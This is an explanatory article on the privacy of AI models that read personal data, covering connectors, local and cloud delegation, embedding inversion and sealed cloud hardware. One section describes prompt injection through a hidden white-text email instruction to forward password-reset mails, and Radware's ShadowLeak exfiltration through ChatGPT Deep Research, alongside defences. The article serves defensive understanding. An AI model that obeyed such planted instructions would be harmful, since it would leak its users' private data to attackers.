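Gemini gives users less choice. To connect Gmail, they have to leave on a setting called Keep activity, which also lets Google use their chats for training and human review. At the launch in January, Woodward described the training data as limited information such as prompts and answers. Venkatachary's paper from the same month also lists summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's data. For AI Mode, the chat feature in Google Search, Google says the "summary" of a brief email may be the email itself. Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material before training on it.

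Gemini may also keep some kind of copy. Google warns that after a user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini's behaviour may not change for days. A purely live search would stop finding the email at once, so Google presumably stores something derived from the mailbox, such as an index or conclusions about the user.

Microsoft sells both designs, mainly to companies. Its "synced" connectors copy data into an index. Its "federated" connectors, according to Microsoft, fetch data live through MCP and store none of it in Microsoft 365. They still send records to the assistant, which federated access in the stricter sense would not do. A synced index can go out of date, as an export can. Microsoft notes that one synced connector's routine updates don't handle deletions, so an item deleted at the source stays in the index until the next full update.

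### Permissions wider than the question

In Christmann's example, the football question needs about a hundred of the user's roughly 40,000 records, but permission to read mail normally covers the whole mailbox. It often covers actions as well. Anthropic points out that Google's consent screen for Claude mentions sending email, which a user who only wants a count doesn't need. Lahjouji and Colaco list such excess permissions as one of four main causes of leaks from AI agents, because one mistaken or hijacked step can then reach far more than the task required.

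Some of this excess is hard to avoid, since an assistant can't know what its user will ask next month. Under MCP, if a server does not state which scopes a request needs, the assistant asks for every scope the server advertises and leaves the user to decide. When a company sets up its own Google connector for Claude and leaves the scope field empty, Anthropic defaults to requesting "cloud-platform", a scope that covers Google's cloud services in general.

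A connector may read much less data than it has permission to read. According to Anthropic, Claude reads a user's data only when a request requires it, and retrieves the minimum it needs. That minimum is small for "When is my dentist's appointment?", but for the football question it could be most of a year's mail. Users also have to trust the provider to keep to the minimum, and anyone who stole the token would have access to everything it permits.

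Incremental consent, added last November in a revision of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), is making narrower permissions more practical. A mail connector can start with permission only to read. When the user asks Claude to invite the team to dinner, the server refuses the call and specifies the missing scope, and the user then sees a request for permission to send. This limits what the assistant can do, but not which emails it can read.

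Limits on which records an assistant can read exist mostly for companies. OpenAI lets its business customers exclude Outlook messages with certain sensitivity labels and block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders or files. Researchers have gone further with permissions tied to a purpose or a task. For example, the user might allow the assistant to read mail from match weeks, for this question only. Ordinary software, rather than the model, would have to enforce the rule, because even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly, according to Lahjouji and Colaco.

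### Instructions hidden in the mail

Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their mailbox. An attacker could send a message with the subject "Pizza on Sunday?" and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look for password-reset emails and forward them. When the user asks the football question, the assistant searches for "pizza", opens the message, and reads the hidden instruction. This kind of prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the mail as one stream of text.

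The security company Radware demonstrated an attack of this kind, ShadowLeak, in September 2025. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to Gmail, followed instructions hidden in an email to collect personal details from other messages and send them to a web address the researchers controlled. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so security software on the user's computer could not detect the transfer. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published its findings.

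An obvious defence is to require the user's approval. By default, Claude asks before it sends or forwards mail or shares a file. In its Auto mode, an automated check decides which actions need approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky ones. Approval works less well for reading, because approving 600 emails one at a time is impractical. ShadowLeak needed only an assistant that could read the mailbox and open a web address, so requiring approval to send mail would not have stopped it.

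Providers also train models to resist such instructions and monitor what the models do. These measures help, but OpenAI states that its own do not eliminate the risk. Each connector adds a source of untrusted text. If a user adds a workout tracker through a small developer's MCP server, that server could also return such instructions. Google warns that it does not control, monitor or secure such servers.

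A sturdier approach enforces the limits in software outside the model, so they hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. Lahjouji and Colaco describe systems that sharply reduced the success of injection attacks in tests by restricting an agent's calls to those its task requires. They consider *information-flow control* the most useful of the advanced defences. It labels each piece of data with its source and permitted destinations, and blocks any call that would send the data elsewhere. In one design, the system fixes its plan from the user's trusted request alone, before reading any mail, and provably blocks leaks through flows the plan does not authorise.

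For the football question, such a plan would contain searches, a comparison of dates and a count. No step sends anything, and text in an email cannot add a step that does. ReQAP's operator tree has the same advantage, since the model that writes it never reads the records. An attacker could still corrupt the answer by inventing a dinner, but could not use the plan to get at the user's passwords. This defence makes the assistant less flexible. It cannot follow an instruction such as "do whatever Anna asks in her last email", because text in the mailbox would have to determine the next step.

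### Who can read what

With live connectors and a cloud model, the exposure grid looks like this:

| Who can read it? | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Parts of it, from the searches and any context the assistant sends | Their own, as before | The searches each one receives | No, unless the assistant saves it there |
| Assistant provider | Yes | Everything its calls return, and more whenever it uses the permission | Yes | Yes |
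| Other software on the device | If it can read the chat window | Only what the chat displays | Only what the chat displays | If it can read the chat window |
| Outside attackers | Through the chat account or the provider | Through a stolen token, prompt injection, the chat account, the provider or a service | Through prompt injection or the provider | Through the chat account or the provider |
| Courts and governments | From the provider's stored chats | From a service, or from the provider if it keeps what it retrieved | From the provider, if it keeps them | From the provider's stored chats |

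## Send the cloud model only part of the request

A connected assistant sends its provider whatever its searches return, while a fully local assistant doesn't use the provider's model. Delegation is meant to avoid both problems by having a local model get help from the cloud model without sending it the private part of a request. Its supporters point out that the hard part of a request is often not the private part. For example, a cloud model can help a job applicant with the tone and structure of a letter without information that identifies the applicant.

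There are four main ways to divide the work. The cloud model can write a plan that the device carries out. The local model can rewrite the request without the private details. Software can keep the sensitive steps on the device and send the others to the cloud. Or the device can search a remote index by sending only an embedding of the question.

### The cloud plans and the device executes

The model that writes ReQAP's operator tree is never given the records, so a cloud model could write the tree for the football question and the user's laptop could run it. The provider would learn that the user plays football and eats Italian food, but would not receive the mail, the match dates or the final count. This might improve accuracy only slightly, because Christmann and Weikum's own 1-billion-parameter planner nearly matched GPT-4o on their benchmark.

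Keeping the calendar on the device protects the user only if the question itself reveals nothing sensitive. The provider can infer from "How often did I see my oncologist last spring?" that the user probably has or had cancer, before any program has opened the calendar. The number of visits adds little to that. The user is normally signed in, so the provider also knows who is asking.

The device could hide the revealing word from the cloud model. The plan for counting visits is the same for an oncologist as for a hairdresser, so the local model could send "PERSON_1" instead and put the real word back before running the plan. This fails if the user wants the cloud model's knowledge as well as its planning. For example, the cloud model can't usefully answer "Am I taking anything I should avoid during chemotherapy?" if "chemotherapy" is hidden.

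Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, used this kind of substitution for agents, which work through a task in many steps. In their example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank and wants to know what will be left after she pays $1,000 in rent. The cloud model sees only the placeholders BALANCE and RENT and replies with an instruction to subtract one from the other. The device then does the sum with the real numbers. In a longer task, PAAC repeats these steps:

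1. A local model reads the new text and proposes which words to hide, following a checklist that the user can edit.
2. Ordinary code swaps those words for placeholders and records each pair in a table on the device.
3. The cloud model plans the next action using the placeholders.
4. Code on the device puts the real values back and carries out the action.
5. The local model summarises the result, which goes through the first two steps before the cloud model sees it.

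Once a value is in the table, the code hides it in every later message, even if the local model fails to detect it there. A value that the local model never detects goes to the cloud unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC with a 4-billion-parameter local model, Qwen3-4B, and a cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, on tasks from two benchmarks for agents: τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and GAIA, which requires more varied use of tools. The table shows the share of tasks completed. PAAC's figures are for its strictest privacy setting, which hides product names and search results as well as names, emails and dates. No details were hidden from either model when it worked alone.

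| Tasks | Local model alone | PAAC | Private details PAAC sent to the cloud | Cloud model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 49.3% | 64.0% | 15.7% | 88.7% |
| Shop (115) | 37.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 59.6% |
| GAIA (20) | 5.0% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 48.3% |

PAAC did much better than the local model alone on all three, and nearly matched the cloud model on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, hiding the details substantially lowered PAAC's completion rate from the 84.7% it reached when it hid nothing. Even at the strictest setting, between a sixth and a fifth of the private details reached the cloud.

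PAAC also protects only the exact words it hides. The cloud model needs the placeholders' labels to plan, so the label "ONCOLOGIST" still reveals that the request involves an oncologist. A vaguer label such as "PERSON" would be safer but gives the planner less information. Yuan and colleagues mention a similar problem with travel planning. If PAAC hides the destination and the device has no tools for maps or flights, the cloud model can't use its information about the place.

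### Rewriting the request

The simplest way to protect a job-application letter is *redaction*, which means removing or replacing identifying details before sending the text. Small models, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, can find many of these details automatically. But a cloud model that receives only "[REDACTED]" in place of these details can't adapt the letter to the employer.

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, proposed that the local model should write a new request instead. They call the task "privacy-conscious delegation". The user's request contains *n* private units, such as names, companies and places. A trusted but weaker local model writes a prompt for an untrusted but stronger cloud model, and the system should produce the best possible answer while revealing as few of the units as possible. Leakage is the share of the units that are still present in the outgoing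 prompt:

Leakage = (private units present in the outgoing prompt) ÷ *n*

If a letter names the applicant, the employer, a university and a city, and the outgoing prompt still contains the city, leakage is 25%.

In one example from the PAPILLON paper's data, a user wanted a formal email about a job at Wipro, an Indian technology company, in the city of Noida. PAPILLON's local model sent the cloud model a request for a formal email to the human resources department of "a company". After the cloud model returns a draft, the local model combines it with the original request, so the finished email can name Wipro.

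Li and colleagues tested this on PUPA, a collection of 901 real ChatGPT requests containing personal details. Many are job and visa applications, business documents or quoted emails. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the device and GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, PAPILLON's answers were at least as good as ChatGPT's original ones for 85.5% of the test requests, with an average leakage of 7.5%. Redaction alone leaked nothing but reduced GPT-4o-mini's score from 88.2% to 77.2%. A language model judged the answers, and human raters agreed with it only about two-thirds of the time.

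The local model scored 81.5% when it answered the original requests alone, so delegation added four percentage points. It also leaked some personal data and introduced a few new kinds of error. For example, when one user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON's local model sent the cloud model a question about cost-effective transport.

### A small local model that did better alone

Local models have improved since then, and *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation made the answers worse. Its system, also called P2Skill, splits a request into parts, and the local model flags any part that contains personal details. Unflagged parts go to the cloud unchanged. The local model answers the easier flagged parts and rewrites the others. A program then checks each rewritten part for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses, and any part that fails stays on the device.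 Finally, the local model combines the results into one answer.

Ryu and colleagues ran P2Skill and several older methods on 600 requests from PUPA, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. In the table, an answer counts as good if a language model did not judge it worse than GPT-4o's answer to the original request.

| Method | Good answers | Identifiers sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B alone, on the device | 87.7% | 0% |
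| PAPILLON with Gemma 4 E2B | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| P2Skill with Gemma 4 E2B | 69.0% | 15.6% |
| Automatic redaction (Presidio and GLiNER) | 45.2% | 22.8% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 3B | 24.2% | 26.3% |

Before the final test, Ryu and colleagues recorded the hypothesis that P2Skill would preserve quality more often than Gemma 4 alone. Gemma 4 alone did so more often, and the difference was statistically significant. The other two local models they tried also did better alone than with P2Skill.

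PAPILLON's leakage rate was 26.3% in this test, far above the 7.5% in its original test. The main reason seems to be that the local models were smaller, since Li and colleagues had already measured 24.9% with Llama 3.2 3B. How much a user reveals therefore depends heavily on which model writes the outgoing prompt, and the models that fit on a phone are not the ones that leak least.

With Gemma 4, most of the identifiers that P2Skill leaked were in parts of a request that the model had wrongly marked as clean, and the others survived the rewriting. The rewriting also seems to lose useful information. Ryu and colleagues tried a simpler version that kept a whole request on the device if any part of it was flagged and otherwise sent it unchanged. It beat P2Skill on a combined measure of privacy and quality with both local models they tested it on.

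Delegation may still be useful despite these results. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current cloud model might be much further ahead of Gemma 4. Ryu and colleagues also did not select requests that were too hard for the local model, which are the ones a user would most want help with.

### Facts that identify a person without a name

All these leakage figures count explicit details such as names, companies and account numbers, but miss ordinary facts that together identify a person. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, give the example of a request that contains no name but describes a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted at a particular hospital three months ago, takes aspirin every day, and wants advice about exercise.

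Suppose the hospital fits 50 stents a month and one patient in 25 is 67 years old. Only two people would match the description. Knowing that the patient takes aspirin narrows it down very little, because most people take it after getting a stent. A filter that looked only for people's names would send all these details to the cloud and record zero leakage.

Privacy researchers use *k* for the number of people who match a description. The smaller *k* is, the easier it is to find the person. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tried to make PAPILLON take *k* into account. They used a language model to list the facts that a text discloses and estimate what share of the population each one fits, given the others. Multiplying these shares by the size of the population gives *k*. They then collected 166 real requests in which people disclosed things about themselves, and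 used them to tune PAPILLON's instructions towards better answers and a larger *k*.

With Llama 3.2 3B, tuning raised the share of good answers from 54% to 67% and reduced the leakage of explicit identifiers from 29% to 11%. But leakage rose with four of the six local models, including from 35% to 67% with the largest Qwen model. This may be partly because the tuning did not penalise explicit leaks.

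The estimates of *k* hardly changed, and they look too high. Llama 3.2 3B's average score after tuning corresponds to about 160 million matching people. Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that their estimator may often have found nothing usable and fallen back on its default of 400 million English speakers. They also did not check the estimates against real population statistics, so their work demonstrates the problem more convincingly than it supports a solution.

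Attackers can already use such facts to identify people on a large scale. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to pick out identifying details from people's posts, search for candidates with matching details, and check the most likely ones. With internet access, their agent identified with high precision both users of the forum Hacker News and participants in anonymised interviews for Anthropic. A human investigator would have needed hours for each person.

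The assistant provider often already knows who the user is, because the user has signed in and perhaps paid with a card. Removing the user's name from a letter therefore hides very little from the provider. Removing names does protect other people mentioned in the letter, and it limits the harm if the text later leaks without the account details. To keep a fact such as the stent from the provider, the local model has to remove the fact itself.

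Withholding a personal fact is often impossible when the fact is the reason for the request. Advice on exercise after a stent has to account for the stent, and probably the patient's age. Hu and colleagues tested their system on requests of this kind, and repeated rewriting reduced leakage only from 46% to 30%. The system then had to rely on its final checks, which hold back unsafe text and refer it to a person. On a more varied set of requests, it released 67.5% automatically with no measured leakage.

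The method Ryu and colleagues used to develop P2Skill can expose personal data, because a cloud model reads the original requests during tuning to judge the local model's work. This is acceptable with public test data, but a user who tuned P2Skill on their own mail would be sending that mail to the provider.

### Routing by sensitivity

If rewriting a request loses information and still leaks personal data, it may be better to divide the task between the device and the cloud. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a product that does this for Apple silicon Macs in September. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that a cloud model breaks the task into steps and does the web research and harder reasoning, while a local model on the user's Mac handles the steps that involve private files.

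This approach works well for the job application, because the cloud model can research the employer's recent projects while the local model reads the applicant's CV and writes the letter. It is less suited to the football question, where almost every step after the planning involves private records, so the cloud model can do little more than plan.

Perplexity's Privacy Gate, a classifier on the Mac, checks data before it leaves the device. According to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), this includes prompts, tool output, the assistant's memory and logs. When the gate finds something sensitive, the user decides whether that step should run locally. Users can still choose to upload everything, as Android Authority notes. Perplexity doesn't charge for work done on the Mac, which gives users a financial reason to run steps locally.

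The gate can stop only what it detects. Perplexity has published a classifier, *pplx-pii-masking*, that labels nine kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, and rates how sensitive a whole conversation is. None of the nine is specifically about health. If the Mac app uses this classifier or a similar one, the oncologist question might pass the gate unless the overall rating or the catch-all category flagged it.

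Where a task starts also matters. Perplexity's hybrid tasks start in the cloud, so a detail that the gate misses may leave the Mac at the outset. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* contrasts this with Perplexity's Portable Computer, which starts on the device and sends work to the cloud only with the user's permission. Portable Computer's approach seems the safer default for private data.

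Yuan and colleagues object that sending each request to either the local or the cloud model works only if that model can handle it. A step that is both private and hard suits neither model. Perplexity's approach eases this problem by splitting the task first and by offering local models with up to 35 billion parameters, much larger than those in the academic tests. It is hard to say how well this protects users, because Nuñez reports three demonstrations by the company but no measurements of leakage. In one demonstration, a lawyer's agent sent out only anonymised legal questions.

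### Sending only an embedding

Sometimes the user needs information from a remote collection rather than help from a cloud model. An applicant might want to find job adverts that fit their experience without uploading a CV. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the device convert the query into an embedding and send only that, which the remote index then matches against its documents. This would not help with the football question, since answering it requires the user's own records.

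Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the idea on 285 legal and medical queries. Searching by embedding instead of sending the text kept 99.9% of the ranking quality, and they report that none of the 708 sensitive names and terms could be reconstructed. Masking those names and terms in the text still exposed 61% of them and reduced search quality by 24%.

An embedding is not encrypted, and attackers can often turn it back into text. In the best-known method, vec2text, one model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess and compares it with the original embedding, and a second model uses the difference to correct the guess. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings are as close as possible. In the best setting tested in 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

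Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the attack on newer embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the football question. They reconstructed 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. The health prompts may have been easier because many share stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Training the attack took about 60 hours on five graphics cards, which many attackers could afford.

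The operator of the remote index is especially well placed to reconstruct text from embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several reconstruction methods, all of which need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The operator has access to the model, because the documents and the query must go through the same one to be comparable. Zerhoudi and colleagues concede that an attacker with this access can recover meaningful fragments, especially from short queries with distinctive words. Their reported zero is therefore weak evidence that the queries would stay private.

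The available defences have gaps. Adding random noise to the embedding hinders ordinary attacks, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise first. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defence, in which the user multiplies the embeddings of both the query and the documents by a secret number. That could protect a private archive on a rented server, but not a search of somebody else's job adverts, because the user doesn't control how the operator stores them.

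### Writing the answer together

Some researchers use a cloud model and a local model together to choose each token (a word or part of a word). For example, the cloud model might receive only the request for a job-application letter, while the local model also receives the CV. Each model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software combines the two sets of probabilities to choose one. The device can either send its probabilities to the cloud or combine the two sets itself and send back only the chosen token.

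The device can reveal what the CV says even if the file is never uploaded. After the words "I currently work at", the local model's most likely next word is the employer's name. If the device uploads the model's next-word probabilities, it uploads that name too. If it sends only the chosen words, the cloud still receives the finished letter.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much private information leaks this way. They wrote questions that a model could answer only by using a private passage, and gave that passage only to the local model. On medical questions, the local and cloud models together reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the better model alone.

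To measure the leakage, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 100 most likely tokens at each step. When the device uploaded its probabilities, these lists contained 56.6% of the tokens in the private evidence needed for the answer. When it sent only the chosen tokens, the cloud model's own lists contained 43.0%, though some of these may be words it would have predicted from the question alone. With a simple prompt, the cloud model could reconstruct about 40% of the words in the private passages from the lists, a figure that probably includes many common words. A more determined attacker might recover more.

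The proposed remedy is to upload a probability only when its effect on the next word justifies the risk. This cut the exposed evidence by 76% on the medical questions and 87% on everyday ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The remedy helped little when the device sent only the chosen tokens, reducing the figure from 43.0% to 40.4%, because the device must still send a token at every step.

### When delegation pays

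Delegation makes most sense when the local model can't do the task alone and the difficulty doesn't come from the private details. In PAAC's tests, the local model completed only 5% of the GAIA tasks by itself, and the cloud model could plan many of them without seeing the private details. Similarly, a lawyer's hard question about case law can still make sense without the client's name.

Many of the requests in PUPA were not hard enough to need a cloud model. If a small local model can write a good application letter, sending even a disguised version of the request to the cloud adds risk for no benefit. For the stent question, however, the cloud model might give better advice, but only if it has the private facts. The user then has to choose between accepting a weaker answer and sharing those facts with the provider.

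For the football question, only the plan is worth delegating to the cloud model. Reading the mail and working out which dinners were Italian require private data and account for much of the difficulty.

### Who can read what

The table shows what the assistant provider can read. Where the device sends only an embedding, it shows what the operator of the remote index can read. Attackers who break into the provider, and courts that order it to hand over data, can get the same information for as long as the provider keeps it. The original records remain on the device and with the services.

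| Version | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud plans and the device executes | Yes, though placeholders can hide parts of it | No, apart from details the local model fails to hide | The plan; with PAAC, also summaries with placeholders | No with ReQAP; with PAAC, a version with placeholders |
| Rewriting the request | A rewritten version | Any private details that survive the rewriting | The cloud model's own draft | The draft, before the device restores the details |
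| Routing by sensitivity | Yes, unless the gate stops it | Those the gate misses or the user agrees to share | Those of the cloud steps, and any local results sent back | If the last step runs in the cloud or the device sends the answer back |
| Sending only an embedding | Often in part, and sometimes word for word, through inversion | No | Which documents matched | No, if the device writes it |
| Writing the answer together | Yes | Partly, by reconstruction | The chosen words, and in some systems the local model's probabilities | Yes |

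## Process the data in sealed cloud hardware

Delegation works poorly when the cloud model needs the private facts, for example to advise a user on exercise after a stent. Apple, Google and some other companies argue that users can send such facts to the cloud if the machine receiving them can prove that nobody else can read them, including the company that runs it. The user can then use a model far too large for a phone without relying on a promise about what the provider's staff will look at.

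This would help a lot with the football question. If the provider can't read any of the mail, the assistant can search as much of it as it needs to count accurately, without further reducing the user's privacy.

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, explains that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the text is then unencrypted in the server's memory. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says its service for businesses now also hides prompts from Cohere itself during processing.

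### How the device checks the machine

A trusted execution environment keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, only the virtual machine that uses a segment of memory can decrypt it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The server's operating system and the software that divides the server among virtual machines can't.

Encrypted memory isn't enough by itself, because the operator could load a program that copies every request to a log. The device therefore also needs *attestation*, a signed proof from the hardware of which software it is running. A request typically goes through these steps:

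1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a digest of the software it loads. A digest is a short string that changes if anybody alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the digest with a secret key tied to the chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the digest with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved software on that machine can decrypt it.
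5. The software decrypts the request inside the trusted execution environment, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. It erases the request and everything it computed from it.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program erases the user's data. Somebody has to examine the program to know that, so the protection depends on what the company lets outsiders see.

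### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. "Stateless computation" means a server keeps nothing after it answers. "Enforceable guarantees" means the technology enforces the rules, so users don't depend on a policy. "No privileged runtime access" means staff have no special access, even when something breaks. "Non-targetability" means an attacker can't single out one user's requests. "Verifiable transparency" means researchers can check that the servers run the same software they have inspected.

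To meet this last requirement, Apple publishes its servers' programs in executable form, along with tools for studying them. Researchers can also access live servers in a research mode through Apple's bug bounty programme. Apple's devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved.

*Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, who welcomes this openness but points out that consumers often can't inspect code themselves and have to rely on researchers and regulators.

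### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system for its Pixel phones in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a request first passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. The phone then opens an encrypted connection to a server inside an AMD trusted execution environment. That server passes the request to other servers, each of which must first prove its identity, and finally to the Gemini model. An anonymous token shows that the phone is allowed to use the service but doesn't reveal whose phone it is. Google's staff can't log in to the servers, even in an emergency.

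The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In the 2025 version, these did not have a standard trusted execution environment, but Google described them as a "hardened" platform with comparable properties.

The 2025 version also gave outsiders less to inspect than Apple's. Google published digests of its server programs but not the programs themselves, so researchers could tell that a program had changed but not what the new version did. Phones also relied on Google to check the whole system's attestation. An internal Google service compared servers with reference values kept inside Google and gave a secret key to those that passed, and phones accepted servers that could show they held the key.

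Google let an outside security company, NCC Group, examine the system for several months. The Hacker News (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing flaw in the relay that could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because the traffic of many simultaneous users makes the timing hard to interpret.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that this September Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. This narrows the gap with Apple, although a record of software versions is most useful when researchers can also study the software.

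### Where the new Siri runs

Apple's new Siri is the most ambitious test of this approach so far. At a demonstration in June, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule online, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation that included the recipe, and prepared to send it to a group chat. Sullivan points out that an assistant that does this needs access to mail, messages, photos and calendars, which Apple had spent years keeping separate.

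Apple (2026) announced the new Siri that month, and Apple released it on 14 September. It runs in three places:

| Place | What runs there |
|---|---|
| The user's device | The search index of the user's data, the software that carries out actions in apps, and one or two local models, depending on the device |
| Apple's servers, with Apple's chips | The standard cloud model and an image model |
| Google's data centres, with NVIDIA's chips | The strongest cloud model, for complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools |

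Apple's standard local model has 3 billion parameters. Apple says its newest devices also have a model with 20 billion parameters, which uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Apple built all of its new models in collaboration with Google.

For the football question, the phone would presumably search its own index for matches and dinners, then send the relevant records to a server if a local model couldn't finish the task. Data from other companies' apps appears in the index only if their developers add it, so workouts from a sports watch might be missing.

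Google owns the machines that run the strongest model, but Apple controls the software on them and says its promises are the same there as on its own servers. The machines combine security features from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google made the underlying host software open source so that others can inspect it. Apple has also added a pop-up that tells users when a feature sends data to Google's cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026).

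In June, Apple said that the protections at Google would gradually become complete over the summer, and that it would give details of the research programme later in the year. Sullivan argued at the time that people would largely have to take Apple's word that the arrangement is secure until researchers could inspect it.

Siri's past conversations are also stored separately from the servers that erase everything. Apple syncs them between the user's devices through iCloud, its storage service, so the questions and answers remain after those servers have erased their data.

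### Why memory is harder to hide

A server that erases everything has no record of what the user asked yesterday. Apple therefore keeps the index on the device, which sends the relevant data with each request. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping personal data in the cloud instead, because it soon outgrows a single device, users can lose it along with the device, and they expect the same memory on their phone and their laptop.

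The memory inside a trusted execution environment is limited and expensive, so years of mail have to be stored on ordinary disks. Encryption hides the contents of each record, but the operator can still see which records the software reads. Suppose an email from an oncology clinic arrives at 10:02, and the disk stores a new encrypted block a second later. If a question the following week makes the software read that block, the operator can guess what the question was about. Kaviani and colleagues consider the pattern of reads nearly as revealing as the text of the question, because a search retrieves records that resemble the question.

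*Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a plan to keep each user's memory in encrypted cloud storage, with the keys held only on the user's devices. Google promises "on-device privacy" for this memory. When the model needs it, the device connects to a trusted execution environment, which decrypts the data, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts it all again. A user could look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and bring them up later on a laptop. Google presents this as a possible use, not as a product.

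Since only the devices hold the keys, an assistant of this kind probably couldn't consult its memory while all the devices are switched off, which would rule out some overnight work. The design can also be inefficient. According to Kaviani and colleagues, the software has to load the user's entire memory for every request so that the records it loads reveal nothing about the question.

### How Opal hides what it reads

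Opal, first published in April 2026, gets the same protection without loading everything. It uses *oblivious RAM*, a method of reading from storage that hides which item is being read. The storage holds encrypted blocks in a tree. For every request, the software reads a fixed number of blocks along one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, at most one of which it needs. It then assigns the item it read to a new random path, so a second request for the same email looks like a request for something else. Doubling the data adds only one level to the tree, so the work per request grows slowly.

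The number of reads must also be the same for every question. If a question about a dentist's appointment needed two reads and a question about last year's dinners needed 200, the operator could tell them apart. Opal therefore retrieves 200 candidates for every question and passes the best 10 passages, each about 50 words long, to the language model.

Choosing the right passages is important because there are so few. Opal keeps a small map of people, dates, projects and types of record inside the trusted execution environment. For "What did Alice say about the budget last Monday?", it uses the map to rule out everything that doesn't involve Alice or that day, then searches the rest by meaning. The operator sees neither step because both happen before Opal reads from the disk.

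Opal also protects against an operator who secretly restores an old copy of the memory, for example one from before the user corrected a mistake. The user's device keeps a counter that goes up with every request, and the software rejects any copy whose counter doesn't match.

Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal with about 1,300 questions on a simulated year of one person's life, made up of 184,000 emails, messages, documents and other records. A language model judged that the passages Opal retrieved contained the answer for 57.3% of the questions. Searching by meaning alone scored 13 percentage points lower, and Graphiti, a memory system without Opal's protections, scored 52.2%. The assistant could still misread the passages, so it would probably answer fewer than 57.3% of the questions correctly.

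They also compared Opal with a version that loads the whole memory each time. A Google team confirmed that this version was a reasonable implementation of the team's design.

| | Opal | Loading the whole memory |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per question, with 524,000 entries | 12 megabytes | 4.8 gigabytes |
| Time per question | 2.27 seconds | 4.56 seconds |
| Time to store a new item | 0.48 seconds | 6.53 seconds |
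| Computing and storage per user per year | $1.72 | $32.07 |
| The same, including the language models | $3.68 | $34.03 |

The costs are estimates for a service with a million users. The times come from an open model with 20 billion parameters running in sealed hardware, while the 57.3% comes from a Google model running on Google's regular cloud service. The open model was less accurate, so users might not get both the best speed and the best accuracy.

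Kaviani and colleagues report that a major AI provider is considering Opal for a service with millions of users. Opal costs less than $4 per user per year, so cost would be a weak reason for the provider to reject it.

Opal could not answer the football question, though, because the count depends on about a hundred records and Opal gives the model only ten passages. Raising that limit would make every other question slower and more expensive, because Opal has to process them all in the same way. Splitting the question into many small searches would show the operator that the user had asked something complicated. To save space, Opal also discards most of what it stores after about a year. This lowered its accuracy from 56.2% to 51.7% in a three-year simulation, and it would make any count that goes back further unreliable.

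### Attacks on the hardware

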